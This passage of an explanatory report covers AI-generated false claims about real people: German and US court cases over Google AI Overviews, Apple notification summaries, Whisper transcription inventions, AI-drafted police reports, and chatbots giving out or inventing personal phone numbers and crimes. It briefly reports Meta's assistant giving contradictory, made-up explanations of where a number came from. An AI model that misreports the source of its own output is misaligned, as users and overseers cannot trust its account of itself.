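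The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google answered the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overviews eventually changed, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the company with the dubious firm. But Google gave no binding promise to stop, and the court found that, even on Google's own account, the old claims might return.

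### Whose statement is it?

The case depended on whether Google had made these claims itself or only helped people find them. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an "indirect interferer", which becomes liable only once someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A "direct interferer" causes the harm itself and is liable whether or not it was at fault.

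Google argued that it automatically displays other people's information and does not adopt it as its own. Its lawyers told the court that users can see from the links where the information comes from and know not to trust AI blindly. Google also denied that the complaints had revealed an obvious violation, saying it had no way of knowing whether the publishers had ties to the other firms.

The judges treated the overviews as Google's own statements because they gave a "Yes" in answer to the question, arranged the material under headings found on none of the linked pages, and included advice for readers. Above all, they contained claims found on none of those pages. Google was responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and only Google had influence over its algorithms.

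Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, adopted the lenient rule for search engines because the internet would be unusable without them, and because their operators can't investigate what strangers write on their own pages. The Munich judges found that neither reason applies to an AI Overview, since people can still find things through ordinary links, and Google can compare its summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. The lenient rule would also leave victims with little recourse. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because it never accused them, and they could hold Google to account only if the error was obvious at first sight.

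The court responded to Google's argument about links by saying that an overview, much like a newspaper headline, is a complete statement that people can understand without clicking on anything. Someone who makes a false statement remains responsible even if the audience could have disproved it with more research. The judges also noted that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link.

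This reasoning is most convincing for claims that appear in no source. It is less clear how far it extends to summaries that faithfully repeat what a web page states, as in the Berlin trade mark case. A perfume maker objected to AI answers that compared its scents with cheap imitations, and the court found on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, that Google does not steer the content of such summaries. According to the extract in Beckmann (2026), *LG Berlin II*, Google only creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's material. The two decisions don't contradict each other, because the Berlin court had to decide a different question under trade mark law, which was whether Google used the brand in its own commercial communication. The facts also differed, since the Berlin summaries repeated comparisons that web pages had made, while no web page made the accusation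 in the Munich case.

The publishers had complained twice, so the Munich court left open whether Google must check every summary before showing it or only after someone complains.

The judgment also does not prove that every claim about the publishers was false, because German law requires whoever makes a factual claim that damages someone's reputation to show that it is true. Google could not do so with reviews by unknown customers. The publishers had better evidence against the supposed ties to other firms, a sworn statement that none existed.

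The publishers lost on two points, one of them also because of the burden of proof. They objected to a claim that they worked with a debt collection company. That claim is not disreputable enough to shift the burden to Google, so the publishers had to show it was untrue, and their sworn statement did not address it. They also wanted to stop Google from claiming that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. The court refused because neither overview contained that sentence. At most, readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves, which a court can't forbid.

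Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that the company was set to appeal. Because the injunction is an interim measure, the appeal cannot go beyond the higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice is more likely to consider the issue through a case from Hamm, where a court based a similar duty on unfair competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal. Vetrugno also lists two rulings from September 2025. A Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect a person's reputation, to a claim that a chatbot had made up, and a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a search provider can be liable under competition law.

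### The wrong professor

In September 2026 the regional court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to a case about a person. The claimant was a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until June. On 28 August a colleague told him what came up in a search for his name together with "Freistellung", the German word for suspension from work. According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), AI Mode's answer was that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and a six-figure settlement from his employer.

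None of this was true of him. The events concerned another former senior figure at the same hospital, and the newspaper articles that AI Mode linked did not name the doctor. To protect people accused of crimes, German newspapers often leave out their names. If these articles did so too, the omission left AI Mode with a description of an unnamed man who had held a senior post at a particular hospital, and the query supplied the name of a colleague who also fitted it.

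The doctor wrote to Google the same day to explain the mix-up, but Google told him it would take no action. A formal warning from his lawyer on 15 September did not help either, and further searches brought up similar texts. On 24 September, the court prohibited the three versions he had complained about (case 8 O 268/26), as Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. The whole process took less than four weeks. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* adds that the judges issued the order without hearing Google first.

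The judges had good evidence that the text was false, since the doctor had given a sworn statement and they already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else. In a passage that Pfitzer quotes, they also reason that Google would have discovered the error if it had confronted its own AI with the doctor's objections. This is more doubtful, because chatbots often back down when a user contradicts them, and the AI might also withdraw a true accusation if a guilty man denied it. The Munich court's proposal to compare the summary with its sources is much more reliable. Here, that check would have revealed that the linked articles didn't mention the doctor's name.

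In both German cases, the claimant wanted to stop a statement and did not have to show that Google was at fault. That makes these cases much easier to win than an American claim for damages.

### A former operative with a life sentence

James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in a federal court in Illinois. In the television series *Black Bird*, which dramatises his story, the FBI sends a prisoner to befriend a suspected serial killer and get him to confess. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later said the sentence was for murdering three women. His complaint states that the Wikipedia article contained nothing of the kind.

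Google has allegedly called this an unknown error by its AI. Most likely, the AI swapped the roles of Keene and the suspected killer. Most pages about Keene's story must also describe the suspect, often in the same paragraph, and a model that confuses the two men will attribute one man's crimes to the other. This can happen even when their names are not similar and the system retrieves the right pages.

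Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to go ahead in September 2026. Google had argued that AI Overviews are starting points for research, not statements of fact, and had pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes". A similar argument helped OpenAI against Walters. Durkin did not accept it at this stage because the parties dispute whether the notice appeared.

Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he has to meet the same standard of fault as Walters. To show what Google knew, he cites two complaints in May 2025 and another after 27 June, which he claims were followed by a private apology. The amended legal complaint of 14 October 2026 lists new statements from that summer. On 15 June 2026, an AI Overview allegedly still said he was serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina.

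That statement is probably the most useful to him, because it repeats the substance of what he had told Google was false a year earlier. The others are weaker on this point because their errors differ from the life sentence he had complained about. In July and September 2026, overviews allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene replies that he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. He has not yet proved any of the allegations, and even the amount he is asking for is unclear. The complaint's first page gives it as no less than $2.5 million, but a later passage gives what looks like $250 million.

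The Munich publishers saw their overview improve after they complained, while Keene alleges that his changed for more than a year without becoming accurate.

### How often the links fail to support the answer

Court cases show how these errors happen but not how common they are. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* reports the results of a test that Oumi, an AI start-up, ran for the New York Times. The test covered 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that OpenAI used to compare its models. Oumi tested AI Overviews in October 2025, when they ran on Google's Gemini 2 model, and in February 2026, when they ran on Gemini 3.

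The share of accurate answers rose from 85% to 91%. But Oumi also classed many of the accurate answers as "ungrounded", meaning that their sources did not properly support them, and that share rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the percentages gives a breakdown of all answers:

| AI Overview answers | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate and supported by the sources | 54% | 40% |
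| Accurate but not properly supported | 31% | 51% |
| Inaccurate | 15% | 9% |

So the answers became more accurate, but the links became less useful for checking them. One possible reason is that a stronger model can answer more questions from its training and relies less on the pages it fetches, so those pages may be linked only because they cover the same topic. The figures alone can't confirm this.

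Whether an accurate answer with a link that doesn't support it counts as an error depends on the definition. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh 2025), a test of AI tools for legal research, counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported one. If every link counts as a claim of support, about 60% of the February overviews failed by that definition, rather than 9%. This standard is harsh for a trivia question, where the user still gets the right answer, but sensible for an accusation, because the reader usually has no other way to judge whether it is true.

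JetStream Security also estimates that Google gives tens of millions of inaccurate responses an hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year. That is about 570 million searches an hour, and 9% of them is roughly 50 million. The estimate assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that SimpleQA questions are typical of what people ask. Both assumptions are unlikely, so the estimate is best ignored.

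The 9% error rate doesn't apply to accusations either. SimpleQA questions have one short, settled answer, which some web page generally states. No such page exists for a search that pairs an ordinary person's name with "scam" or "suspension", and the nearest matches may well be about someone else. The error rate for such searches could be far higher. It could also be lower if Google handles queries about named people more cautiously, though the Aachen doctor's colleague found the false text six months after the February test.

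The sources can also be poor. Oumi found overviews that cited Facebook posts and Reddit threads, and a single blog post could be enough to make Google present something false. In that case, the linked page supports the claim but is itself wrong. A person with one determined enemy could be vulnerable to this even if the system never confused two people.

Readers can catch some conflations by opening the linked page and searching it for the name of the person or company. In the Munich and Aachen cases, this would have exposed the error within seconds. It helps much less when the name does appear on pages about the crime, as it does for Keene or a court reporter. Readers then have to work out who did what, which the model may have got wrong.

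## How AI summaries, transcripts and drafted reports change what a person said or did

An AI search summary can accuse the wrong person because the search fetched a page about someone else. A system can also misreport what a person said or did even when it has the right headline, recording or statement and only has to shorten it or write it down.

### Headlines cut to a few words

In December 2024 Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the UK, a set of iPhone features that includes grouping and summarising notifications. That same week, a summarised notification under the BBC's name included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The notification's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the BBC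 contacted Apple to get the problem fixed, and Apple declined to comment.

heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence* points out that it is hard to say what went wrong, because the original headline is not known. Two other cases are easier to trace. In November, the New York Times reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and a screenshot shows Apple's summary read "Netanyahu arrested". Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline* describes a notification that called an anti-vaccine lawyer a "vaccine lawyer".

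In his note on the BBC's complaint, the developer Simon Willison says he understands that a small model running on the phone writes these summaries. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the task is risky for any model. Each notification squeezed three stories into one line, leaving a handful of words for each. The words that prevent a false accusation are often short and grammatically optional, such as "not", "alleged", "anti-", "warrant for" and "she says". Without "alleged", the headline "Police question alleged arsonist" still reads well and has the same topic, but it treats the person as guilty.

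In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that they could change a headline's meaning.

More space doesn't fully solve the problem. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) tested a language model that rearranged doctors' reports into standard templates. Trainee doctors found content unsupported by the original in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). In the 100 reports that scored lowest for textual similarity, the main error was missing text in 63, wrong or misplaced text in 29, and invented text in only 4. Medical reports aren't accusations, but this suggests that omissions deserve at least as much attention as inventions. Omissions are also harder to notice, because there is no suspicious sentence to check.

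### How a witness becomes a suspect

An omission alone can incriminate someone. In this invented example, a man called Marsh has just taken a bottle from an attacker when the police arrive.

| Step | What it contains | Marsh appears as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Recording | Marsh says, "A man in a cap hit Lee with a bottle. I got it off him and he ran." The officer tells Marsh to put the bottle down. | Witness |
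| 2. Transcript | The same words, with the right speakers | Witness |
| 3. Report | "Marsh stated that a man in a cap hit Lee with a bottle. Marsh took the bottle and the man fled. I told Marsh to put the bottle down." | Witness |
| 4. Short summary | "Someone hit Lee with a bottle. Police told Marsh to put the bottle down." | **Suspect (the meaning changes here)** |

Both sentences in the summary are true, so a fact-checker who checks each one against the report will find nothing wrong. The error shows only if someone looks for what the summary left out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes this approach with sworn testimony. It treats some hallucination as unavoidable and tries to show human checkers both unsupported claims and omissions.

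In this example the transcript was correct. Often it isn't.

### Words written over silence

A modern speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper writes its transcript piece by piece, predicting each piece from the sound and the text it has already written. When speech is clear, the sound largely determines the words. During a pause, a gust of wind or a mumble, the sound gives little information, so the model may continue with words that often follow the previous ones and can produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

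For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings in April and May 2023. Whisper added invented phrases or sentences to 1.4% of the transcripts. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people describe pictures, retell fairy tales or talk about their lives. Some speakers have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others form a control group.

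The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts containing invented text to be harmful. Some contained violence or sexual innuendo, others made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and others language typical of video presenters. When one speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added a "terror knife" and the words "he killed a number of people" to the transcript.

Invented text appeared in the transcripts of 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses are partly responsible, since the average aphasia recording had no detectable voice for 41% of its length, compared with 15% for the control group. But within the aphasia group, the recordings with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% compared with 40.6%), so pauses may not be the whole explanation.

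The 1.4% figure is probably too low for Whisper at that time, because the researchers looked for invented text by transcribing each recording twice and comparing the results, which misses any invented text that came out the same both times. But Whisper improved quickly, and when they retested the 187 problem recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text.

The researchers ran those 187 recordings through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the test favored the competitors, because the researchers had selected the recordings for Whisper's failures, and a system that invents text on different recordings would have shown no errors of this kind.

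### Newer measurements

Developers usually judge transcription by its word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words missing + words added) / words spoken

This measure gives every word the same weight. If someone says "Well, I did not hit him", dropping "well" and dropping "not" both give an error rate of one in six. It also can't measure text invented during silence, because it divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. Researchers therefore run the model on recordings without speech and count how often it produces text.

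In a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% for the same model on a different collection. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer systems on files containing only noise.

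| Model | Share of speechless recordings with invented text | Reported in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% | *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* |
| Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% (27.3% after a fix) | Aparin and colleagues |
| Whisper small | 72.6% (14.1% after a fix) | Aparin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Seed-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| FunASR | 29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |

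The two results for Whisper large-v3 show how much the figures depend on the choice of recordings, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The share of ordinary transcripts that contain an invention should be far lower than these figures, because most recordings consist largely of speech. But the figures do show that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI's models.

Whisper's hallucinations can also spread to other speech recognisers. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts, and describes Whisper as the model people use in practice, regardless of leaderboard rankings.

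Several fixes work fairly well on speechless audio. Aparin and colleagues adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% in invented text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes a simpler method, which is to list the most common inventions and delete them from transcripts. This should remove stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching", but it will miss the kind of invention that could hurt someone, such as a one-off sentence about a knife.

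### From body camera to police report

Tools that draft police reports both transcribe and summarise. The best known is Draft One, from Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras. The officer selects a recording, the software transcribes its audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person narrative for the officer to edit and swear to. In 2024 that model was OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group. ACLU (2024) also relays customer reports that the tool did worse with long interviews, pursuits, loud places and radio chatter.

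The digital-rights group EFF found in a 2025 investigation that Draft One doesn't process the video. If a man hands over a knife, the draft can't include it unless somebody mentions it aloud. The software leaves bracketed placeholders for the officer to deal with.

The transcript may also attribute words to the wrong speaker. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), which describes a similar system, lists this among the faults to expect in body-camera data, where several officers, witnesses and suspects may be talking. According to *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI tools for reviewing police footage, one of the worst results for a suspect would be a record that attributes someone else's threats to them. The tools in that study scored only 37.8 to 49.7 out of 100 on shouting and crowd noise when identifying events.

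A language model drafting a report has to write a complete story from an incomplete conversation. The law professor Andrew Ferguson examines this "gap-filling" in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) gives the example of a generated witness statement that described a woman as having "average height and brown hair" although nobody had described her in the interview. Witness statements often include descriptions, so a model can easily add one that sounds right. If police used the invented description to look for her, they could stop the wrong woman.

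The most serious documented error occurred in an Australian test, where a Draft One report stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman said there had been "no threats or anything like that". *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) cites this case from Australia's ABC News. The police were trying the tool on an old case, so the error did no harm, but in a live case a false history of threats could affect the charge or bail.

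Other errors vary a lot in how easy they are to spot. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* describes a December 2025 draft from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. The film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, saw a less obvious error in an "otherwise excellent report", which mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene, according to GeekWire. In September 2024 they told police that they would no longer accept AI-written reports. In their memo, quoted by EFF (2024), they warned that some errors are "so small that they will be missed in review".

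These cases don't show how often Draft One makes such errors, but hundreds of American police departments use it. In a pilot in Warren, Michigan, officers wrote as little as 10% of the report's narrative themselves. A small error can matter because nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas. When a defendant pleads guilty, Fradella and White point out, the police report is often the main account of what happened, and no trial tests it.

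### Axon's safeguards and the missing drafts

Axon's product manager told the Associated Press that the company turns down the model's "creativity dial" so that it doesn't embellish (Fortune, 2024). Such a setting normally makes a model choose likelier words and vary less. That may reduce wild inventions, but it can't restore a "no" that is missing from the transcript, and the likeliest words aren't always true. Koenecke and colleagues set Whisper's equivalent setting to zero, and its output still included the invented "terror knife".

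Axon's other safeguard is the officer, who must edit, review and approve every report. Automation bias may lead officers to trust a fluent draft too readily. The ACLU also worries that reading the draft can contaminate an officer's memory, and a later ACLU article says such problems can't be solved even in theory. An officer whose memory has shifted towards the draft is less likely to notice its errors.

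Comparing the draft with the final report would help, but EFF found that Draft One saves neither the draft nor the edited versions. Officers copy the text into their department's own records system, and once they close the browser tab, "it's gone", according to an explanation of the product quoted by EFF. Axon replies, in a statement in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that police have always kept only the final report, that a permanent log records each use of Draft One, and that reports carry a disclaimer by default.

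The comparison with older practice is weak because, when an officer wrote the whole report, it was clear whose account it was. If a sentence in an AI-assisted report proves false, a court may need to know whether the officer wrote it or the AI wrote it and the officer failed to delete it. A log that records only that someone used the tool doesn't show which.

### Disclosure laws

Utah was the first state to require police to disclose that AI had helped write a report. California followed with a law that its governor signed on 10 October 2025, Kiowa County Press reports. The resulting statute, *Penal Code section 13663*, has been in its current form since 1 January 2026. It requires police agencies to have a policy that each AI-assisted report must name the program, carry a prominent notice that AI was used and include the officer's signed confirmation that the facts are true. Agencies must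 also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

This fixes much of the problem with missing drafts, since a defence lawyer can now see which sentences the officer changed or left alone. But under the statute a draft is not an officer's statement, which will probably make it harder to use against the officer as an earlier, conflicting account. The statute also doesn't require agencies to keep the transcript that came before the draft, so if the draft contains a threat that nobody made, the lawyer has to go back to the footage to find out whether the speech recogniser misheard it or the language model added it.

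Prosecutors can set their own requirements, as King County's did. In November 2026 the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026).

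## How real personal data gets into invented answers

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been in the public eye, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, who had supposedly died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. ChatGPT added that Holmen had tried to kill his third son and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison, the maximum in Norway.

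Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But Trondheim is his home town, he has three sons, and the gap between their ages is close to the one in the story. These details come from *Complaint* (2025), which the Austrian privacy group noyb filed for him with Norway's data protection authority.

The remedy depends on how accurate details like these got into the answer. They make it look as if a file about the person has leaked, but there are other explanations.

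### Four routes and a test

Private-looking details can get into a chatbot's answer in four ways:

- Memorised text: the detail was in the training data and the model reproduces it.
- Fetched data: the system finds the detail while answering, on a web page, in the user's files or in earlier chats.
- Coincidence: the model makes up a phone number or an address that happens to belong to someone.
- An invented leak: the model presents made-up details as private data. A chatbot asked for a neighbour's medical record may write a convincing diagnosis without having seen any record. Nothing has got out, though the neighbour may still suffer from the rumour.

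Three checks help to tell these cases apart. The first is whether the detail is true or belongs to a real person. If neither, the model invented it. Otherwise, the second check is to ask the same question several times from a fresh account, with web search, memory and connected files switched off. If the detail disappears, it probably came from one of those sources. If it still appears, the third check is whether it was in the training data. Only the developer can settle this, by searching the data for the exact string. Outsiders can look for old web pages that contain the detail and test whether the model gives the same answer each time, since made-up digits usually vary.

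| Route | Real detail? | Appears with search and files off? | In the training data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised text | Yes | Yes, often repeatedly | Yes |
| Fetched data | Yes | Usually not | Possibly |
| Coincidence | Yes | Yes, but it usually varies | Not with that person |
| Invented leak | No | Possibly | No |

One answer can combine several routes, including memorisation and invention. For example, a model may reproduce a real phone number from its training data but attribute it to the wrong business.

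### Why models memorise some details

In pretraining, each passage makes the model slightly more likely to predict that passage's words. The model rarely memorises a phone number that appears only once, because nothing in the surrounding text makes those digits likelier than any others, but repetition can lead it to. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated passages with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages with one copy.

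In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family and found that the larger ones reproduced more of their training data. All of the models reproduced more when the input contained more of the text that originally preceded the passage.

Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting repeated passages before training, which is called deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues found that this helped considerably. But deduplication only catches passages that are the same or nearly the same, so a phone number printed under hundreds of different articles can survive it.

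That may be what happened to the Business Insider journalist Rob Price in 2024. Futurism reports that strangers began adding him to WhatsApp groups because Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, had given out his number as its own. ITC.ua suspects that the number was in the training data and notes that Price had written about 300 articles. Reporters often print a number under their articles so that sources can reach them. If Price's appeared under many articles about Meta, the model could have learned to associate the number with the company, though only Meta could confirm this.

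It is much less clear how often models reproduce personal details in ordinary use, since most memorisation research tries to extract training data. In one exception, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots everyday tasks and found that up to 15% of the resulting text matched text on the internet. They counted only matches of at least 50 characters, which can include stock phrases but not a phone number on its own. Their figure therefore shows that models copy text even when nobody is trying to make them, but it isn't a rate of privacy breaches.

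### Holmen's three sons

It is still unclear how ChatGPT got the facts about Holmen's family, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out. They might have appeared on a forgotten web page. ChatGPT could also have taken them from earlier chats if Holmen had told it about his family, but the complaint does not mention any such chats.

Coincidence is more plausible than it sounds. Trondheim is Norway's third-largest city, so an invented Norwegian crime could easily be set there. Three sons are harder to guess, but suppose the chance of getting both details right was one in 1,000. If a million people asked a chatbot about themselves, about 1,000 would get a match that good, and they would be the most likely to be alarmed and complain. A striking match in one published case is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

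Holmen's question, unlike Fred Riehl's request for a legal complaint, didn't hint at wrongdoing, but it did imply that there was something to tell about him. When an ordinary father becomes known throughout the country, the reason is often a crime or a disaster, so a model that has to explain why a private man is notable may invent one of those. If this guess about the mechanism is right, asking a neutral question doesn't protect people from false accusations.

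The true details make the story more dangerous because readers can't assume it is about another man with the same name. An acquaintance can immediately confirm the town and the three sons, but would have to search court records or old newspapers to check the murders. These details identify Holmen but aren't evidence that he committed a crime, since they would be equally true if he were innocent. Readers who confirm them may still be more inclined to believe the accusation. Holmen told the BBC that some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

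### Wrong numbers

When an AI system gives out a private phone number, the person harmed is often someone other than the user or the subject of the question. In Britain in June 2025, Barry Smethurst asked Meta's assistant in WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and got a private person's number. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) calls this a leak in its title, but it is about as plausible that the assistant made up a number that happened to be real.

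Meta told the Guardian that it does not train its AI on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp or on their private conversations. It added that this number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as the train company's own. A British mobile number has 11 digits, so a model that started with the right five had six left to fill in, which gives a million combinations, many of them in use. Because the number was also on the web, the model could instead have memorised it.

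The assistant told Smethurst at one point that it had taken the number from a database and at another that it had made up the digits. Neither explanation is strong evidence of where the number came from, because a chatbot can invent explanations of its own output, including an admission that it leaked data.

In a Spanish case from 2026, the same man's phone number came up repeatedly. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer, received at least eight calls and messages meant for businesses between August and October. The first came from an angry woman who wanted a refund for a pharmacy order and an official complaint form. Her screenshot showed that Google's Gemini Flash had given her Fernando's number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. Other people asked about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes and where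 to take a car for cleaning.

Gemini Flash was the source in most of the cases Fernando could check. ChatGPT was the source in one, where a Russian man looking for work as a cook thought he was writing to a restaurant. Besides giving out Fernando's number, the error led a woman to send him details of a gynaecological treatment she wanted, with her name and photograph attached.

Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that Google said the number might have been a hallucination. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may have appeared on business pages. Fernando, the engineer, has had it only since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, suggests instead that the models may have generated it without any such source, because they produce some combinations of digits more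 often than others.

Chance alone can't explain why ChatGPT and Gemini both gave out Fernando's number. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and most begin with 6, which leaves 100 million possibilities. A model that generated numbers at random would almost never produce the same one twice, so there must be either a source for the number or a strong tendency to produce it. Because two companies' models were involved, a source seems more likely, such as an old business directory in both models' training data. A Google search for the number found nothing, but a page can vanish from the web after a model has been trained on it. The models could also share a tendency if they learned from similar text what a typical Spanish number looks like. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports that nobody has yet established why it was Fernando's number.

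Gizmodo (2026), citing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that a software developer in Israel started getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Gizmodo's journalist then asked several chatbots about himself, and ChatGPT gave out his address and phone number. The journalist's case raises a different problem, because the answer was correct. Gizmodo says the assumed cause is the use of personal data in training, but a chatbot with web search could have fetched the same details.

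*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, covers 178 prompts about brands and seven models. The models gave a phone number for 91% of the prompts, and 64% matched the brand's own customer service page. The agency concludes that the other 36% were wrong. But it also reports that ChatGPT, the least accurate model, was right 68% of the time, which is inconsistent with an average of 64%. If the 64% refers to all prompts, including those for which the models gave no number, then about 30% of the numbers they gave didn't match. Some of those may be valid sales lines. The test also doesn't show how many belonged to private people, which is what matters to someone like Fernando.

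### Accuracy, correction and erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. It also lets people ask for a copy of their data. The law predates chatbots and is easiest to apply when an organisation keeps a record about each person that someone can look up and change.

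OpenAI has no such record. According to noyb, as reported in The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), a public figure complained in 2024 that ChatGPT kept getting his birthday wrong, and OpenAI refused to correct or erase the data, replying that correction was not possible. DailyAI instead reports that OpenAI said it could not fix the error, but that people could ask it to erase all references to them.

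OpenAI explained the technical difficulty more fully in a case that began with the Dutch regulator and ended up with the Irish Data Protection Commission. Someone had asked for all the personal data about them that OpenAI had used in training. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI answered that its training data is not linked to identities and has no index like a search engine's. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, and it had not found this person's, but such a search would miss other mentions. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The person had called an earlier reply unsatisfactory but did not respond when the Commission later asked about the outcome, so the Commission closed the case as settled without ruling on whether OpenAI's answer was good enough.

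That kind of search would be nearly useless in Holmen's case, because the training data probably contains no claim that he killed his sons, and so nothing to filter out.

Regulators have also disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store any, which would leave nothing in it to erase, although its answers could still break the law. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said in its *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must judge each case.

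The law requires reasonable steps but does not specify where in the system a company must take them. The argument that nobody can edit a single fact is therefore a weaker answer to the law than to a demand for a particular technical fix, where it is a good one. OpenAI can stop a false sentence from reaching a user without changing the model. It can also use existing technology to delete stored chats, including the conversation with the murder story, which noyb complains still exists.

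Noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. This request has another problem, because teaching a model the correct facts about a private man would put more of his personal data into it. An answer that the chatbot has no information about him would be accurate enough and better for his privacy. In the birthday case, noyb itself objected that ChatGPT guessed instead of telling users that it lacked the data.

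European regulators have been stricter about warnings than the Georgia judge who decided Mark Walters's case. In 2024, a European Data Protection Board taskforce found that users are likely to take ChatGPT's statements about people as accurate, and that warning them about mistakes is "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted by DailyAI. Mondaq notes that the taskforce presented these views as preliminary.

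Regulators have rarely reached final decisions. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations in 2023, the Polish one after a security researcher complained about invented biographical data. Italy's authority fined OpenAI, which said it would appeal. In February 2024 Ireland's regulator became the lead authority for cross-border complaints about OpenAI, because the company now had an Irish subsidiary.

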